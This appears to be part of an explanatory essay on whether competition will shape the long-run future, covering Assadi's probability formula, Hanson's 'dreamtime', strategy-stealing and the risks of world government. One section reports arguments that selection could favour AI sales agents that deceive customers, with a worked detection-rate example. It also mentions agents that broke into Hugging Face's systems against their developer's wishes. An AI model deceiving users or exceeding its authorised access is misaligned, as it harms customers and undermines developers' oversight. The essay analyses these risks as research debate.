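If nobody can take what others have, a group can ignore its rivals. Foragers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life partly because, for most of history, farmers could not reach them. AI could help defenders fix software flaws before attackers find them, but it could also help attackers find those flaws.

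Over very long periods, the answer may depend on whether attack or defence is easier in space. Attackers have to cross enormous distances, and the expansion of the universe will eventually separate groups of galaxies completely. But a fast projectile could wreck a planet and could come from any direction. Assadi takes no position on which is easier.

Strong defences also don't prevent competition for resources that nobody owns yet. In the interview, Assadi imagines a world where violence is impossible and whoever reaches a star first keeps it. The groups most determined to collect stars might still end up with most of them. A defensive advantage would therefore help people with other aims much less if it arrived only after someone else had claimed nearly everything.

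### A minimum probability

Assadi turns his argument into a formula for the lowest probability a person can consistently give to an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that there will be no world government, a 60% chance that strong coordination will fail if there is none, and a 50% chance that defenders will lack a strong advantage if coordination fails too. The minimum is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. This assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, the figure falls to about 19%.

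The second and third numbers must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier failures have happened. A world that cannot form a government may also be bad at making treaties, so the chance that coordination fails could be higher in that world than in general. Ignoring this would make the minimum too low.

Assadi aims to show how confident a person must be to dismiss the possibility. To bring the minimum below 1%, they have to be more than 99% sure that at least one of the three conditions will arise. They can be less sure about each one, since a failure probability of 0.2 at each stage gives a minimum of 0.8%.

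The calculation assumes that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. If unchecked competition led to one only half the time, the 21% would fall to 10.5%. The conditions might also fail to help, for example because a world government banned the wrong things. If an evolutionary future has a 20% chance even when one of the conditions exists, those cases add another 15.8 percentage points, for a total of about 26%. Most of the risk would then come from worlds where one of the conditions existed but didn't prevent that future.

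The premise could be false in several ways. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Assadi, suggested that groups might want such different things that they would have nothing to compete over, like a penguin and a rainforest bird. Assadi replied that people's aims tend to clash once they start reshaping a shared environment, but he accepted that his paper does not address this possibility. Competition might also be too weak to force anyone's choices, or it might leave people's values intact.

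### Hanson's claim that freedom from competition is temporary

The economist Robin Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime", a brief period in which people can ignore competitive pressure. For the past few centuries, output has grown faster than population, so most people live well above subsistence. A fisherman who barely catches enough to eat cannot be wrong for long about where the fish are, but an office worker who is wrong about foreign politics usually loses nothing. Rich societies can likewise turn down useful technologies, and couples can decide not to have children.

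Hanson expects this freedom to end because growth cannot continue at its present rate. An economy that grew by 2% a year would be about 10⁸⁶ times as large after 10,000 years, a factor greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth in output therefore has to slow long before then. If population kept growing, income per person would fall back towards subsistence.

Digital minds (AI systems or copies of human brains that run on computers) could make this happen much sooner. Suppose their number doubled every month while the economy doubled every year. After one year, 4,096 times as many minds would share twice the output, so output per mind would fall by more than 99.9%. Their owners would have a reason to keep copying them until a new copy earned no more than it cost to run.

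Assadi adds that if invention slowed down, uncompetitive customs would lose the protection that rapid change now gives them.

The argument is weaker for human populations. People in rich countries have had fewer children, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich's predictions of imminent mass famine were badly wrong. Hanson's supporters can answer that groups with large families, such as the Amish, will eventually make up most of the population. But this requires enough of the children to stay in the group. If couples have four children each and half leave, the group does not grow. A research note co-written by the economist Kevin Kuruc argues that passing high fertility from parents to children is not enough to guarantee long-term population growth.

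This objection doesn't apply to digital minds, since an owner can copy a mind without raising a child or winning its loyalty. A law could still limit copying. But unless countries could safely ignore rivals that allowed unlimited copies, the law would have to cover those rivals too, which would require a world government or strong international coordination.

### Whether selection makes AI selfish

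Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection already acts on AI and will favour systems that deceive people and seek power. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) summarises a reply he wrote with another philosopher, Simon Friederich.

Both sides accept that selection can act on things that are not alive. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, it requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds leave more successors than others. AI models meet all three requirements because they differ from one another, companies build new versions from old ones, and successful models get more successors.

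Hendrycks expects competition to spread AI behavior that no one chose. An AI sales agent that misleads customers whenever they are unlikely to notice can use every method available to an agent that never misleads them, and a few more. If companies keep whichever agent sells more, dishonesty may spread without any manager asking for it.

Boudry and Friederich answer that the result depends on who or what does the selecting. Wolves evolved under blind selection, in which the animals that survived and bred passed on their traits, whereas dogs were shaped by breeders, who usually got rid of those that attacked people. AI is more like dogs, because developers decide which models to build on and customers decide which to buy. Neither group wants a model that disobeys it. Even a hostile government building a killer robot would not want one that might turn on its makers.

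Boudry adds that fierce competition can make products safer, as it has with airlines, because passengers avoid carriers they don't trust. This works best when a failure is easy to see and to trace to one company, as with self-driving cars.

Selection by people also has a limit. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Darwin wrote that a breeder can act only on "external and visible characters". Similarly, a developer who rewards an AI for seeming honest may end up with one that seems honest but isn't.

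Whether dishonest AI agents spread can depend on how many of them developers detect. As a rough example, suppose dishonest sales agents gain 10% more successors in each round than honest ones, but developers detect and remove 5% of them. The ratio of dishonest to honest agents then grows by a factor of 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 per round, which would take dishonest agents from 1% of the total to 99% in about 209 rounds. If developers caught 10%, the factor would be 0.99 and dishonesty would slowly decline. In this example, domestication works only if developers catch more than about 9% of the dishonest agents in each round.

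The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 did something their developer had not wanted, so human control over which models survive does not guarantee good behaviour. But mistakes in training can cause bad behaviour without any competition among models, so the incident is not evidence that selection made the agents selfish.

Boudry accepts that AI systems that copied themselves and fought for resources without human control could become dangerous, though in early 2025 he saw no sign of this happening soon. The remaining disagreement about the long run is therefore over whether people will continue to control which AI systems get successors. Competition could weaken that control, as it can weaken other kinds of human oversight, if companies could move faster by letting AI design and choose the next model.

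### Copying the winner's strategy

Even if every AI did exactly what its owners wanted, owners with good intentions could lose influence to others whose aims might be easier to pursue. The strategy-stealing assumption, which Paul Christiano described in a 2019 essay, is roughly that people with any set of values can copy the strategy of their most successful competitors and so keep their share of influence. If that is true, having aims that are harder to pursue mostly would not matter.

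Suppose one group wants to fill new territory with gardens and another wants to fill it with monuments. Both first need energy, factories and defences. The gardeners can build the same factories as their rivals and plant the gardens later, so if they begin with 30% of the world's resources, they can expect to finish with about 30%.

Carl Shulman has made a similar argument about settling space. A group that cares about happiness can spend its early years claiming territory, then use that territory for happy lives once it is safe. The group has to remember its original goal and be willing to wait, but on this view it can compete without giving up that goal.

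If the assumption holds, Assadi's premise is doubtful. The world's inhabitants could compete for a very long time without a government, a treaty or strong defences, and still end up with roughly the mixture of gardens and monuments they had wanted. That mixture might be a compromise they would have accepted at the start, in which case it would not be an evolutionary future.

Values may not all compete equally well, for several reasons. If the gardeners also want to keep human beings alive, they have to protect air, water and farmland that their rivals can ignore. If they refuse to threaten or deceive people, they cannot copy a strategy that relies on either. They may also have to spend resources checking that their successors still want gardens, while a group that doesn't care what its successors want can skip those checks.

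The hardest competitor to keep up with would be one that valued expansion for its own sake. It could burn a region's resources to reach the next region slightly sooner, since it had no other use for them. A group that hoped to cultivate those regions would ruin them by doing the same. If both groups travel the same route and the first to arrive keeps each region, a group that is even 1% faster takes every new region, rather than 1% more of them.

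Coordination helps only when all sides dislike the waste. Gardeners and monument-builders would both gain from an agreement to travel more slowly and save fuel, but a group that wants expansion above everything else has no reason to sign. The others would have to prevent such a group from forming or keep it weak, which might require controlling what kinds of minds people may create.

Patient groups would lose little by waiting if burning all available resources barely increased a group's speed, or if groups could defend their territory with few resources. Nobody knows enough about long-distance space travel to settle the question. The strategy-stealing assumption is therefore a reason to doubt that competition must destroy what people value, but it does not show that those values are safe.

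### Values that competition might produce

A more hopeful argument is that competition among AI systems might produce values similar to human kindness, loyalty and fairness, and for similar reasons. Those human values developed among creatures that competed hard to survive and reproduce. Groups whose members help one another can defeat groups whose members fight among themselves, and people who punish cheats make it safer to cooperate.

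Competition also need not make everything alike. Plankton compete fiercely for light and nutrients, yet thousands of plankton species coexist in the ocean. When one species becomes common, its predators and parasites have more to feed on, which gives rarer species a chance. A future with intense competition might therefore contain many ways of life, even if people today would not have chosen any of them.

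Game theory supports the claim about cooperation under certain conditions. Suppose two AI systems meet repeatedly. Each earns 3 in a round when both cooperate. One that cheats a cooperative partner earns 5 in that round, but the partner then stops cooperating, and both earn 1 in every later round. If δ is the chance that they will meet again after each round, cooperating pays at least as much as cheating when

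3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. AI systems that remembered every past dealing and expected to meet again for centuries would have a strong reason to cooperate. If they could also inspect one another's thinking, cheating would be harder to hide.

But the selfish reason to cooperate disappears when the other side is too weak to punish cheating. A powerful AI that could take 5 in every round would do worse by settling for 3. AI systems might therefore be honest and generous with one another while ignoring people, who could offer them little and do them little harm. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a danger even if AI systems cooperate well with one another.

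Human history gives mixed evidence about how the strong treat the weak. People care for pets and sometimes make sacrifices for strangers who can never repay them, but they also keep billions of animals in factory farms. Human values developed mostly among people of roughly equal power, who met often and could not calculate every consequence of a betrayal. A far more capable AI might work out exactly when betrayal was safe and have no need for a general rule against it.

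Cooperation might also survive while other valuable things disappear. Assadi mentions an extreme case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which digital minds lose consciousness because it does not help them do their jobs. Trade and invention could then continue with nobody there to enjoy them. Competition could not remove consciousness so easily if every mind that can reason about itself is conscious, but no theory of consciousness is well enough established to settle whether this is true.

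Competition once produced human kindness, so the two are compatible. But this is weak evidence that competition would produce kindness again in very different minds, or that those minds would be kind to people.

### How deliberate choice could take over

Competition has not always been the main influence on events. For billions of years, physical processes shaped the Earth, and then biological evolution became the best explanation for much of the life on it. Human culture later changed the world far faster than genes could. Each of these forces gave rise to the next without foresight. On one account of the long run, deliberate choice could for the first time let agents anticipate the forces that might come next and decide which to allow.

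For people to decide the long-run future instead of competition, some person, group or large alliance would need to understand the long-run effects of its actions, care about them and coordinate effectively. It would not have to control everything. A democratic world could leave most decisions to individuals and still notice that a new kind of market or machine was about to lead society in a direction nobody wanted. It could then change the rules before too many people depended on the new market or machine.

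Once established, this kind of steering might last, because those in charge could see threats to it coming. Early successes could also give people better institutions and more reason to trust them, which would make later problems easier to solve. But the risk of losing control would have to be extremely low. At 2% a century, the chance of keeping control for 10,000 years would be only 13%. For a 90% chance, the risk would have to be about 0.1% a century.

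AI could help by predicting the effects of a policy or finding agreements that people had overlooked. But if companies used these abilities mainly to compete, society might become harder to steer. Today, an owner can spend some of a firm's money on good causes or treat employees better than necessary, because rivals are far from perfectly efficient. AI might remove much of that freedom. It could also speed up research so much that people had only a few years to deal with changes that once took generations.

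Deliberate steering requires more than any of Assadi's three conditions. A world government could exist without understanding where its policies would lead, and a safe, well-defended country could drift because its citizens disagreed. Assadi leaves open whether anyone could ever know enough to choose the distant future. If no one can, people freed from competition could act on their preferences but would not know which actions would produce the world they preferred.

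### The dangers of preventing an evolutionary future

Assadi is concerned about what Dafoe calls "value erosion", in which competition permanently and drastically reduces how good the future can be. But an evolutionary future might turn out well, and even if it would erode value, some ways of preventing such a future could be worse.

A world government could become a tyranny, and the economist Bryan Caplan has argued that it might be much more stable than earlier tyrannies. Its subjects would have no freer country to flee to or compare with their own. Its rulers could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind a rival, and they might prefer stagnation because new ideas could threaten them. Hanson raises the milder concern that a government without competitors might slowly decay, as old firms and legal systems often do.

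The features of AI that could preserve good aims could also preserve bad ones. Dictators grow old and their officials sometimes turn against them, but an AI system that enforced a dictator's wishes might not age or rebel. Treaties carry a similar risk if they require close surveillance of every laboratory and data centre, because whoever runs the surveillance gains power over everyone else. Strong defences spread power more widely, but they would also make it harder for outsiders to help the victims of a cruel government.

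People therefore have to compare the risks. Suppose a plan for world government would reduce the chance of value erosion by 5 percentage points and raise the chance of a lasting tyranny by 3. The plan would be worthwhile only if the tyranny were less than about 1.7 times as bad as value erosion. Nobody can estimate these numbers with much confidence, but a plan's supporters cannot ignore the added risk of tyranny just because the plan would greatly reduce the risk of value erosion.

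Assadi suggests that promoting coordination among many countries may be safer than promoting a single government. He also doubts that a serious effort would make the risk of value erosion much lower than if nobody acted. Those who worry most about competition tend to believe that leaders' decisions have little influence on history. If they are right, their own decisions are unlikely to have much influence either, and they may do more good by working on dangers that are closer and easier to reduce.
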